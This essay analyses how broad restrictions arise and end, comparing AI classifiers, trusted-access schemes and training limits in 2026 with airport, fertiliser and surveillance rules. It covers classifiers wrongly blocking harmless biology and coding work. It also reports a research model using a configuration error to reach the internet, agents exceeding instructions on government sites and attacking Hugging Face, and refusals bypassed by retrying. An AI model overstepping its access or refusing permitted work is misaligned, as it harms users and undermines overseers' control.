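In *Anthropic Released Fable 5*, an early user, exploringchatgpt, reports asking Fable to summarise Anthropic's launch announcement and getting an answer from the weaker model. The announcement's discussion of hacking and dangerous viruses may have set off the classifier.

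*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also begun keeping all prompts for 30 days to help it detect attacks and reduce false positives. Some testers withheld their private test questions because of this policy, which made it harder for outsiders to check the model.

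OpenAI's customers had been complaining about its cybersecurity restrictions since the winter. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI sent flagged coding requests to the older GPT-5.2. Repeated flags could downgrade all of a user's requests until the user proved their identity or the restriction lapsed. On the software site GitHub, users had reported dozens of false positives. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user accused the company of locking people out with false alarms about cybersecurity.

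Complaints like these show that false positives happen, but not how often. Anthropic's launch figure, that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, is not a false positive rate either, because it includes requests they correctly stopped and counts sessions rather than requests. If each session had ten requests and the classifiers stopped 0.5 percent of all requests at random, they would interrupt about 5 percent of sessions.

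### Why most stopped requests are probably harmless

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe Fable or any other model. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 1 percent of the harmless ones would stop 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one.

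In general, let h be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly stops. The harmless share of everything it stops is

f(1 − h) / [f(1 − h) + ch]

| Change to the example | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95 | 9,999 | 99.1% |
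| Classifier catches every harmful request | 100 | 9,999 | 99.0% |
| Classifier wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless requests | 95 | 1,000 | 91.3% |
| Classifier wrongly stops 0.01% of harmless requests | 95 | 100 | 51.3% |
| 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | 950 | 9,990 | 91.3% |
| 1 request in 100 is harmful | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51.0% |

Catching more of the harmful requests barely changes the share of stopped requests that are harmful. Stopping fewer harmless ones raises that share much more, but the false positive rate has to fall a hundredfold for it to reach nearly half.

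A classifier with a low average false positive rate can also block all the legitimate requests from one group of users. If biologists send 1 request in 100, and the classifier stops all of their requests and nobody else's, its overall false positive rate is only about 1 percent, but biologists could not use the model for their work.

The five harmful requests that get through are a bigger problem than they seem, because people whose requests are blocked can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI watches for repeated flags on an account as well as checking individual requests.

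A classifier can be worthwhile even if 99 percent of the requests it stops are harmless. If one of the 95 harmful requests would have led to an epidemic, stopping it justifies rerouting 9,999 harmless ones, especially when another capable model answers them. But the classifier achieved nothing if the people behind the 95 could have got the same help elsewhere.

### Narrower classifiers and verified users

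Anthropic first narrowed the biology limits on August 7, 59 days after the launch. It rewrote its rules for what the classifier should stop, describing harmless uses in detail. It also consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions went to a weaker model about 85 percent less often. Fable could now explain a blood test or help a doctor with clinical work.

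Fable 5.1 followed in September with looser limits on cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60 percent fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool.

| Subject | Restricted at launch | Allowed by September 2026 | Still restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Finding flaws in source code | Writing exploits, penetration testing, scanning compiled programs for flaws |
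| Biology | Almost everything | Most health, clinical and educational questions | Virology, toxicology, molecular design and other professional research |

The percentages are ambiguous. Anthropic also described the 60 percent as a fall in false positives, but part of it came from permitting searches for software flaws, which the classifiers had previously blocked on purpose. That was a rule change, like taking scissors off the prohibited items list, so the 60 percent is a poor measure of whether the classifiers had become more accurate. In August the company applied the 85 percent to all biology requests that Fable handed over, but in September it applied the figure to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Professional biologists probably gained much less than the figure suggests.

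Both companies offer professionals trusted access. OpenAI began its programme in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explained the reason using the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from a thief who has stolen the code. The company admitted that earlier restrictions had made honest security work harder.

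By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrated them with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When asked for code that exploited the flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 either raised a security warning or offered safer help, such as a program to check for vulnerable versions. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified defender, but offered only defensive help when asked to run it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to a smaller group, built a tool for attacking live sites and used it to break into a local test server. OpenAI said it had trained that version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable.

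Trusted access is a good solution to the biologists' problem in the example, because it removes false positives for the people who get most of them. But as with PreCheck, verified users can still misuse their access, so OpenAI continued to block them from stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. It also required individuals with the most permissive access to protect their accounts against phishing, since a stolen account would give a criminal the same permissions.

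Anthropic has been slower to open access for biologists. In June it said some researchers and companies could join its access programme in the coming weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government, and expected to open applications to scientists soon. Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, was still available only to a set of American organisations, so a virologist in Europe could not get the restricted help, however harmless the work.

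The limits also tend to tighten as models improve. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* puts GPT-6 Cyber in the company's "Critical" risk class, which is higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber's. Both models get additional automated checks, and OpenAI may temporarily limit a customer's access while it reviews suspicious activity.

### Whether the blocked help would have mattered

At least one jailbreak, the method in the Amazon report, probably would not have taken an attacker much beyond existing tools. When Anthropic examined the report, every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit that Fable had produced. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they need, and how easily others can find them. The Amazon method would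 presumably score low on the first.

The best public evidence on biology comes from a trial of hands-on laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading AI models of the time. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the kind of help that a classifier would have withheld.

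Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Because only nine people succeeded in total, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI making it 2.6 times as high.

The results showed signs of a smaller benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

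A biology classifier in mid-2025 would therefore probably have denied a novice only modest help. Anthropic's assessments of its 2026 models are more worrying. In August it said Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, meaning help they could not find anywhere else. In September it reported that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to a given target did so, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the next risk tier in its safety policy, and it kept the same biology safeguards.

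Hong and colleagues studied novices, who struggled with laboratory work as well as with knowing what to do. Anthropic says it also worries about well-funded groups, which may employ skilled staff and need help only with the design work. A model that designs proteins well could help these groups even if it cannot teach a beginner to grow cells.

Anthropic's assessments also have a weakness, because they mostly measure performance on tests and in exercises. Hong and colleagues warned that good scores on biology tests had not led to much success in the laboratory. Their trial is too old to show that Fable's limits are unnecessary, but it is a good reason to run another with current models before making such limits permanent.

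Some people try to get around the limits. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that in September the company cut off users who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Their attempts make the danger more credible, but do not show how much Claude would have helped them.

### OpenAI's pause and its internet rule

OpenAI banned internet access during training after an incident. In September 2026 one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1, a suspension of 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's staff also stopped using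 those models.

The first reports suggested a different cause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote for the Associated Press that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after it disclosed a review of how its agents had behaved on federal websites that summer. In one case, the agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions. The disclosure on September 25 cannot have prompted the pause if training had already stopped on September 20, though the summer's incidents may have made managers more cautious.

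The halt was OpenAI's second in three months. The first lasted two weeks and followed a cyberattack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Afterwards OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Fortune reported that staff must pause the training run or test if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

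Under that procedure, a false positive that is hard to explain stops the work, much as an odd-looking object at a checkpoint delays a passenger. But OpenAI has a strong reason to make its alarms more accurate because the delay holds up its own work, whereas airport officers lost nothing when they confiscated nail clippers.

The September pause ended quickly, but the limit on internet access outlasted it. On October 23 OpenAI said it would no longer let its frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This limit is much broader than the incident, in which one model exploited one error. OpenAI could have corrected the error and kept live access for training runs that were meant to have it.

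OpenAI's explanation makes the wider rule reasonable. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reported that OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend), its monitoring systems, and the security of the internet's infrastructure. Correcting one configuration error would not have fixed any of these. OpenAI can improve its research and monitoring, but much of the internet's security depends on other people.

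By early December the rule had applied to about nine weeks of training, and OpenAI had not announced an end date. As with the airport limit on liquids, the rule's end seems to depend on technical progress that nobody can schedule.

The comparison with airports is weaker for customers, because the rule applies while OpenAI trains a model and so did not directly take any capability away from the public. Future models might be somewhat worse at tasks that involve live websites if they cannot use such sites in training, but there is no public evidence of that yet.

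No law requires the rule, so OpenAI can drop it at any time. When the company announced the September pause, it said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. That week, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

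## Why some broad restrictions last and others never start

Nearly every case so far began with a restriction that somebody imposed, which makes the link between attacks and broad restrictions look stronger than it is. People remember the scissors ban because they met it at every airport, but a forecast about AI also has to count the less memorable cases in which an attack brought no broad restriction. Senator Gregg's encryption plan failed, but nobody had shown that the September 11 hijackers used encryption. Fertiliser and rented trucks are better tests because attackers definitely used them.

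### Fertiliser after Oklahoma City

On April 19, 1995, Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal office building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made mainly of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, killing 168 people. Ammonium nitrate is also used in mining explosives and first-aid cold packs, according to *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now responsible for ammonium nitrate security.

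The first response was voluntary. MPR News' *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists* (2011) reported that the federal explosives bureau and the Fertilizer Institute, a trade group, set up a scheme for reporting thefts and other suspicious activity. Researchers also looked for a way to make the fertiliser inert, which would have removed the danger without restricting anyone, but did not find one.

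In December 2007, more than twelve years after the bombing, Congress ordered DHS to register buyers and sellers and check their names against the terrorist watchlist, normally within 72 hours. Sellers would have to verify each buyer's identity and registration, keep records for two years and report thefts within a day. Registered farmers could still buy the fertiliser, so this was trusted access rather than a ban. Congress also told DHS to consult farming officials and businesses so that the rule would not unduly burden farmers.

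The Department of Homeland Security proposed the rule in August 2011. Its *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011) estimated that the rule would cover between 64,986 and 106,236 farms and businesses, including golf courses and garden centres, and would cost $300 million to $1.04 billion over ten years, mostly for checks at the point of sale.

DHS estimated that the Oklahoma City attack cost $1.35 billion and that the rule would cost an average of $95.5 million a year. It concluded that the rule would break even if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years. No similar attack had occurred in the sixteen years since the bombing. That is very little evidence, but it suggests that even a rule that stopped every attempt would have cost slightly more than it saved. If the rule stopped only half of all attempts, it would break even only if there were one about every seven years.

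DHS held public meetings that autumn and stopped taking comments on December 1. The next step in its official timetable came in June 2019, when it released a technical study and asked for comments on it. DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) still listed the rule as a long-term action. CISA planned to issue a revised proposal on a date "To Be Determined". Nothing public suggests that it has issued one since.

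A likely reason for the delay is that DHS had nowhere to enforce the fertiliser rule. Airline passengers already had to walk past a screener, but DHS would have had to build a checking service for thousands of fertiliser sellers. DHS was also under little pressure to hurry, because nobody repeated the attack. Industry opposition does not explain the delay. By 2011 the Fertilizer Institute's spokeswoman was calling the regulation "necessary", and the 15 commenters who had discussed registration three years earlier all wanted it to be simple.

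### Rented trucks

On July 14, 2016, a man drove a rented 19-tonne truck through a crowd in Nice, France, and killed 86 people. On January 1, 2025, another man drove a rented pickup into crowds on Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14. As far as public reports show, neither attack led a government to stop ordinary people from renting such vehicles.

Both cities turned to barriers instead. A barrier protects a crowd from any vehicle, including one the driver owns or has stolen, much as a cockpit door protects the controls whatever the hijacker is carrying. After attackers used hired vehicles in London in 2017, Britain set up a voluntary scheme in which rental companies train staff to notice suspicious customers and share information with the police.

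A ban on renting trucks would have burdened people far more than the ban on scissors did. Passengers could still pack scissors in a checked bag, but someone moving house has no substitute for a truck. Checks on renters would have been less of a burden but easy to pass. The New Orleans attacker, an American citizen and Army veteran, would probably have passed a watchlist check like the one proposed for fertiliser.

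France did tighten other restrictions after Nice. It had been under a state of emergency since the Paris attacks of November 2015, which gave the police wider powers to search homes and put suspects under house arrest. On the day of the Nice attack, President François Hollande had said that the emergency would end on July 26. Parliament extended it by six months instead. An attack can therefore prolong a broad restriction unrelated to the weapon used, and someone looking only at rules on trucks would miss this.

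### Ratchets, cascades and blame

In the 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs offered the best-known explanation for why emergency powers last. Higgs found that American government grew suddenly in each great crisis and shrank afterwards, but usually remained larger than it would have been on its earlier growth trend. The comparison with the trend matters because a government that was already growing would be larger after a war even if the war had changed nothing.

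The tendency of emergency measures to outlast the emergency is called the ratchet effect. Econlib's economics encyclopedia gives the example of New York's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. A 1987 CNN Money article on Robert Higgs's book adds income tax withholding from wages, which also began during that war and never stopped. Higgs thought such measures last mainly because a crisis changes what people think government may do.

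The economist Tyler Cowen objected to Higgs's account, arguing that governments also grow without crises. Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. The objection persuaded a writer at Econlib (2014) who had believed Higgs for over a decade. It is a good argument against using crises to explain the overall size of government, but it matters less for a single rule such as the liquids limit, which plainly began with the 2006 plot.

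*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a fear can spread until officials feel they have to act. People judge an event to be more likely when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, public talk about a danger makes it easier to recall, so more people find it plausible and talk about it too. Some people who know little about the danger take others' concern as evidence, and some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Activists, companies and officials sometimes start a cascade on purpose.

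One of the three main examples of a costly error in Kuran and Sunstein's article is the response to TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. The government tightened airport security within weeks, but investigators later concluded that a fuel tank explosion, not a bomb, had destroyed the plane. Kuran and Sunstein also wrote that cascades often do good by drawing attention to problems that people have long ignored.

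A cascade explains the start of a rule better than its survival. Kuran and Sunstein thought that mistakes caused by a cascade "may last indefinitely", but the liquids limit has lasted despite years of open mockery by passengers. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues raised a different objection to Sunstein's work on risk in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argued that risk rules also endorse contested cultural values, so public opinion about risk is not simply a mistake for experts to correct. For instance, flight attendants who want no blades in the cabin may understand the odds of a hijacking well and be expressing a view about what a workplace should be like.

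Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians try harder to avoid blame than to win credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to somebody else or join the popular side. They may even give up the power to decide. In 2018 Congress wrote the knife ban into law, which took the decision away from the TSA, so no administrator since then has had to choose whether to keep the ban.

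### The official's choice

Weaver's idea can be written as an inequality. Suppose an official is considering whether to lift a rule. Let p be the chance of another attack that people would connect with that decision, B the blame the official would then face, and G the credit for lifting the rule. An official who cares only about blame and credit keeps the rule as long as

p × B > G, or in other words p > G / B

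Stewart and Mueller's break-even test includes two things the inequality omits: the rule's cost to the public and the share of attacks it prevents. By that test, a ban that costs $46 million a year and stops 1 percent of attempts is worth having only if the chance of an attempt is at least about 9 percent a year, assuming a loss of $50 billion. If, purely for illustration, the blame were a thousand times as great as the credit, the official would keep the ban at any risk above 0.1 percent. If the true risk were between 0.1 and about 9 percent, the official would therefore keep a ban that costs more than it saves.

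The burden on the public can still matter indirectly, by raising G. The laptop ban gave Gulf airlines strong reason to press for its end, while a passenger who loses ten seconds to a search for scissors has little reason to campaign. The shoe rule was unusual because almost every traveller disliked it, so Secretary Noem could expect credit for ending it. New equipment helps by reducing blame, because an official can point to the better scanner if something goes wrong.

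Failing to impose a rule carries a different risk of blame from lifting one. If someone bombed another building with ammonium nitrate, the public could blame DHS and several presidents and Congresses for the missing rule, but could not blame one official for lifting it. This may partly explain why the fertiliser rule has stalled while the knife ban has survived.

Nobody can measure B or G in advance, so the inequality is too easy to fit to any outcome afterwards. When the TSA allowed small scissors in 2005, flight attendants, relatives of September 11 victims and members of Congress had made clear whom they would blame for an attack. The only evidence that Kip Hawley expected enough credit to outweigh that blame is that he went ahead. He may simply have thought that the change made passengers safer.

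### A broad rule that few people mind

Officials who fear blame will keep useful rules as well as useless ones, so a rule's long life does not show that it is excessive. In the autumn of 1982, somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. That November the Food and Drug Administration ordered tamper-resistant packaging for most medicines sold without a prescription. The order covered other companies' products, and tablets and liquids as well as capsules, and it is still in force 44 years later.

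Few people object to tamper-evident packaging. It adds a little to the price and takes a few seconds to open, but customers can still buy everything they could before, and no shop assistant has to judge whether a customer looks dangerous. Using it across all brands also helps, because a poisoner who could not open one brand unnoticed might otherwise switch to another.

The rule requiring tamper-resistant packaging is easy to defend mainly because it is cheap. There is little direct evidence that the packaging saves lives. Poisonings from tampered medicines were very rare before 1982, and they did not stop completely afterwards. In 1986, cyanide in painkiller capsules killed a woman in New York and two people near Seattle.

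Whether officials would adopt a rule knowing what they know now is a better test of it than its age. The requirement to seal medicine bottles would probably pass. The ban on small scissors failed in 2005, when the TSA concluded that they no longer posed a significant risk. The liquids limit is harder to judge because the answer depends on which scanners an airport has.

### Do expiry dates work?

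Ending an ordinary rule requires an official who is willing to sign the decision, but a rule with an expiry date ends unless enough people agree to keep it. If rules last because officials fear being blamed for ending them, expiry dates should help.

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act is a well-documented test. The law, which President George W. Bush signed 45 days after September 11, let the FBI ask a secret court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things" for terrorism and espionage investigations. Congress set Section 215 and 15 other sections to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of the 16 permanent and gave Section 215 and the other remaining section a new expiration date. Congress then extended Section 215 several more times, once for only a few months and once for four years.

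The public could not properly judge the power during those votes, because the government was secretly using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed this in June 2013. In January 2014, a federal privacy board said it could not find a terrorism investigation whose outcome the phone records had changed. Section 215 lapsed on June 1, 2015. The next day Congress revived it but ended the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. That left the FBI mainly with an older power covering a few kinds of business, such as hotels and vehicle rental companies.

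The expiry dates did help opponents in 2015, because Congress had to vote when the public knew what the government had been doing. Opponents had achieved much less while the programme was secret. Although the power had an expiry date from the start, it lasted over 18 years.

An expiry date can also end a rule that nearly everyone involved wants to keep. In 2007 DHS began regulating security at chemical plants where terrorists might steal or release dangerous substances, including ammonium nitrate. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites out of some 45,000. It required them to meet 18 security standards and sent inspectors to check. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote, and its legal authority expired.

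CISA officials told GAO that companies saw the loss as a significant risk. Everyone GAO interviewed said the worst part was losing a service that checked workers and visitors against the terrorist watchlist. The service had covered about 500,000 people and cost CISA about $500,000 a year. Companies cannot do these checks themselves because the government does not give them access to the list.

Restoring even part of the programme has been difficult. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer the checks voluntarily, but CISA did not agree. The number of CISA staff working on chemical security had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year. Three years after the programme ended, the agency had still not assessed the effect on security, so nobody can say whether the expiry was a mistake. Companies regretted the expiry even though they had been paying to comply, which is some evidence that it was.

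France's state of emergency also had an end date, which parliament extended six times. Shortly before the emergency ended in November 2017, parliament passed a law that kept versions of several of its powers in force until the end of 2020. In 2021 another law made them permanent. An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew emergency powers, but they can still keep most of them.

### The cases side by side

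| Restriction | Trigger | Breadth | Length | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knives in the cabin | Attack, 2001 | Almost all knives | 25 years so far | Still in force |
| Nail clippers | Same attack | Far beyond the weapons used | Under 4 weeks, if at all | A clearer list |
| Small scissors and tools | Same attack | Beyond the weapons used | 4 years, 3 months | TSA judged the risk low |
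| Lighters | Statute, 2004 | All lighters | Almost 28 months of enforcement | A second statute |
| Shoes off | Failed bombing, then a later plot | Most passengers | Almost 19 years | The secretary's decision |
| All liquids | Foiled plot, 2006 | Almost all liquids and gels | 47 days | Laboratory tests |
| Liquids over 3.4 ounces | Same plot | Most liquids | 20 years so far | Still in force in the US |
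| Liquids on flights to Russia | Threat, 2014 | All liquids, one pair of countries | 4 weeks | Expiry date |
| Laptops | Intelligence, 2017 | Large electronics, ten airports | 4 months | Airlines met new conditions |
| Medicine packaging | Poisonings, 1982 | Most non-prescription medicines | 44 years so far | Still in force |
| Checks on fertiliser buyers | Attack, 1995 | At least 65,000 farms and businesses | Never started | No final rule |
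| Limits on renting trucks | Attacks, 2016 and 2025 | None | Never started | Cities used barriers |
| Section 215 | Attack, 2001 | Almost any business record | Over 18 years | Expiry date |
| Chemical plant security | General fear of terrorism | About 3,200 sites | 16 years | Expiry date |
| Encryption backdoors | Attack, 2001 | All encryption products | Never started | Gregg dropped the plan |
| Encryption exports | Cold War policy | Most encryption products | Decades | Loosened in 2000 |
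| Intrusion tools | Sales of spyware | Tools and know-how | 13 years so far | Narrowed in 2017 |
| Order on two Anthropic models | Report of a jailbreak, 2026 | Every use | 18 days | Company commitments |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Government request, 2026 | Every use | 12 days | Government approval |
| Australian AI duties | Breach, 2026 | All frontier developers | Not yet law | Not applicable |
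| Fable's classifiers | Expected misuse | Much of hacking and biology | 6 months so far | Narrowed twice |
| No internet in OpenAI's training | Configuration error, 2026 | All frontier models | 6 weeks since announcement | Still in force |

These 22 cases are not a random sample. Nine are American airport rules, and nobody has a full list of attacks that led to no restrictions, so the table cannot show how often an attack brings a broad restriction. It also understates how long some rules will last, because they are still in force.

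The number of deaths does not predict which restrictions start. The 2006 liquids plot killed nobody but led to a broad ban on liquids, while attacks with rented trucks in Nice and New Orleans killed 100 people and led to no similar ban on trucks. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" in *Dark Speculation* for people's tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. That tendency may explain why officials look for the last attacker's weapon, but it cannot explain why they did not broadly restrict trucks.

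Existing legal authority and a place to enforce it are a better guide to whether a broad restriction takes effect. Officials could ban knives, liquids and laptops within days because they already had authority over airlines and passengers already went through checkpoints. The Food and Drug Administration could give orders to a limited number of drug companies, and the Commerce Department needed only one letter to Anthropic. Gregg's plan, by contrast, needed a new law. The fertiliser rule had a law behind it but no checkpoint where officials could enforce it. Congress can pass a new law quickly after a huge attack, as it did with Section 215, but that law gave investigators more power and did not take any product away from the public.

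Higgs's ratchet fits many of the rules that officials relaxed themselves. A size limit replaced the total ban on liquids, closer inspections replaced the laptop ban, and encryption exporters still had to file some paperwork. The ratchet fits rules with expiry dates less well. Section 215 and the chemical programme had each lasted more than 15 years, but little of either remained after they lapsed without a replacement.

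Fear of blame helps explain why some restrictions lasted longer than others. Small scissors and shoes stayed restricted until an official was willing to call the remaining risk acceptable. The laptop ban and the order on Anthropic's models ended much sooner because companies could meet the government's conditions, which gave officials new precautions to cite. For most of the time the liquids limit was in force, airports could not offer officials such precautions.

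## What differs when the capability is software

Most of the restrictions that lasted covered physical objects. An AI model differs from a physical object in several ways that affect whether a broad rule is adopted and how long it lasts.

| Difference | Is a broad rule more likely? | Is it more lasting? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a hosted model | Yes, one order reaches every user | No, officials can lift it as quickly |
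| Control of an open-weight model | Only before release | Doubtful, because copies circulate |
| Location | No, honest users lose more | No, more of them object |
| Recognition | Yes, harmless and harmful requests look alike | Yes, there is no size limit to relax |
| Records | No, developers can restrict single users | No, if somebody counts the errors |
| Turnover | Yes, a fixed threshold catches more models each year | On paper, though it may miss the danger |

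### Withdrawing a model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. Anthropic could therefore withdraw Fable 5 from everyone on the day the commerce secretary's letter arrived, and restore it the day after he lifted the order. Airport rules take longer to reach every officer. Officials can easily impose or end a broad rule on a hosted model because each step takes one letter.

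Nobody has this control over an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, explains that developers who publish a model's files can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or take the model back. Users can remove the safeguards, though they may not need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

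Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, much as researchers once looked for a way to make ammonium nitrate inert. The AI Security Institute reported in October that this was effective in open models that work with proteins, but that fine-tuning (further training by whoever downloads the model) might undo the effect.

Officials who worry about an open model therefore have to act before its release. They cannot restrict only its dangerous uses, because users can remove any classifier attached to it, so their choice is close to all or nothing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it had a side in that debate.

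How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on general scores as of December 3. The gap in hacking ability is wider. In July the AI Security Institute put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a figure at the upper end of that range for a newer open model, but it uses a different index, so it does not show that the gap has grown again.

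The lag limits how long a restriction on closed models can do much good. Fable 5 appeared on June 9, so at a lag of 4 to 7 months an open model would match its hacking skills between early October and early January. After that, Fable's classifiers would still block honest programmers, but attackers could download a substitute. The date may be later, because the institute warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April. Officials will then have to choose between keeping a limit that no longer protects much and extending it to open models.

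### Losing a capability everywhere

A passenger who couldn't carry nail clippers onto a plane could still pack them in a checked bag or use a pair at home. If a developer blocks a capability in a hosted model, people lose it wherever they use the model. Fable's first biology limits applied to a doctor in a clinic as well as to people with bad intentions. A broad limit on software therefore burdens honest users more than an equally broad checkpoint rule, and more of them have reason to object. That should make such limits rarer and help end them sooner. Anthropic relaxed its biology limits after 59 days, while the TSA took more than four years to allow small scissors.

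On the other hand, AI users can avoid a limit more easily than air travelers can. A programmer whose request Fable hands over can try a competitor within a minute, whereas every American checkpoint uses the same list. Customers who leave also stop complaining, so a company may keep a limit for longer than its users would like. If a rule covered every hosted model, only open models would offer a way to avoid it. These would appeal to both hospitals and criminals because they run privately and their makers cannot change or discontinue the copies people already have.

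### Telling attackers from defenders

The TSA could limit blades to 2.36 inches, and an officer could check them with a ruler. No similar measurement can show whether a request for code is dangerous, because security teams and criminals ask for the same things and sometimes use the same tools. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that specialists had designed to run AI agents in authorised break-ins, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

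A developer that cannot separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones has to stop both or allow both, which makes broad limits more likely and harder to relax. The TSA could go from banning all pointed scissors to allowing four-inch blades, but a rule against writing exploits has no comparable number to raise. To relax that rule, the developer needs other information, such as who is asking, whose computer the code will run on and what else the user has requested. Trusted access supplies some of this information for professionals who can prove who they are, but a student learning the same skills at home will find that harder to do.

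### Logs and privacy

Airport officers kept almost no record of the harmless things they took, so nobody knows how many nail clippers they seized. An AI developer can log every request and have people check a sample of those its classifier blocked to see how many were harmless. An officer who finds an odd item also doesn't know what the same passenger carried last month, whereas a developer can use its logs to identify a suspicious account and restrict it without restricting other customers.

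Both uses of logs should make broad limits rarer and shorter-lived if the people reading the results want fewer false positives. Developers usually do, because false positives drive customers away. An official who ordered the limit might care more about the harmful requests that got through. Outsiders cannot check the results because the developer holds the logs.

Keeping records of what people ask chatbots reduces their privacy. People ask about illnesses, legal trouble and unreleased products, and some testers have already withheld questions because of Anthropic's 30-day retention policy for Fable. Others may also find new uses for the records, as the government did with phone companies' records under Section 215. Customers who mind this most can run an open model on their own machines, where the developer can't see or stop what they do.

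### A fixed threshold among changing models

New models arrive every few months, so a rule about particular models soon goes out of date. Lawmakers can avoid this by writing a threshold into the rule. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not ban such models. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can change the threshold.

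A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

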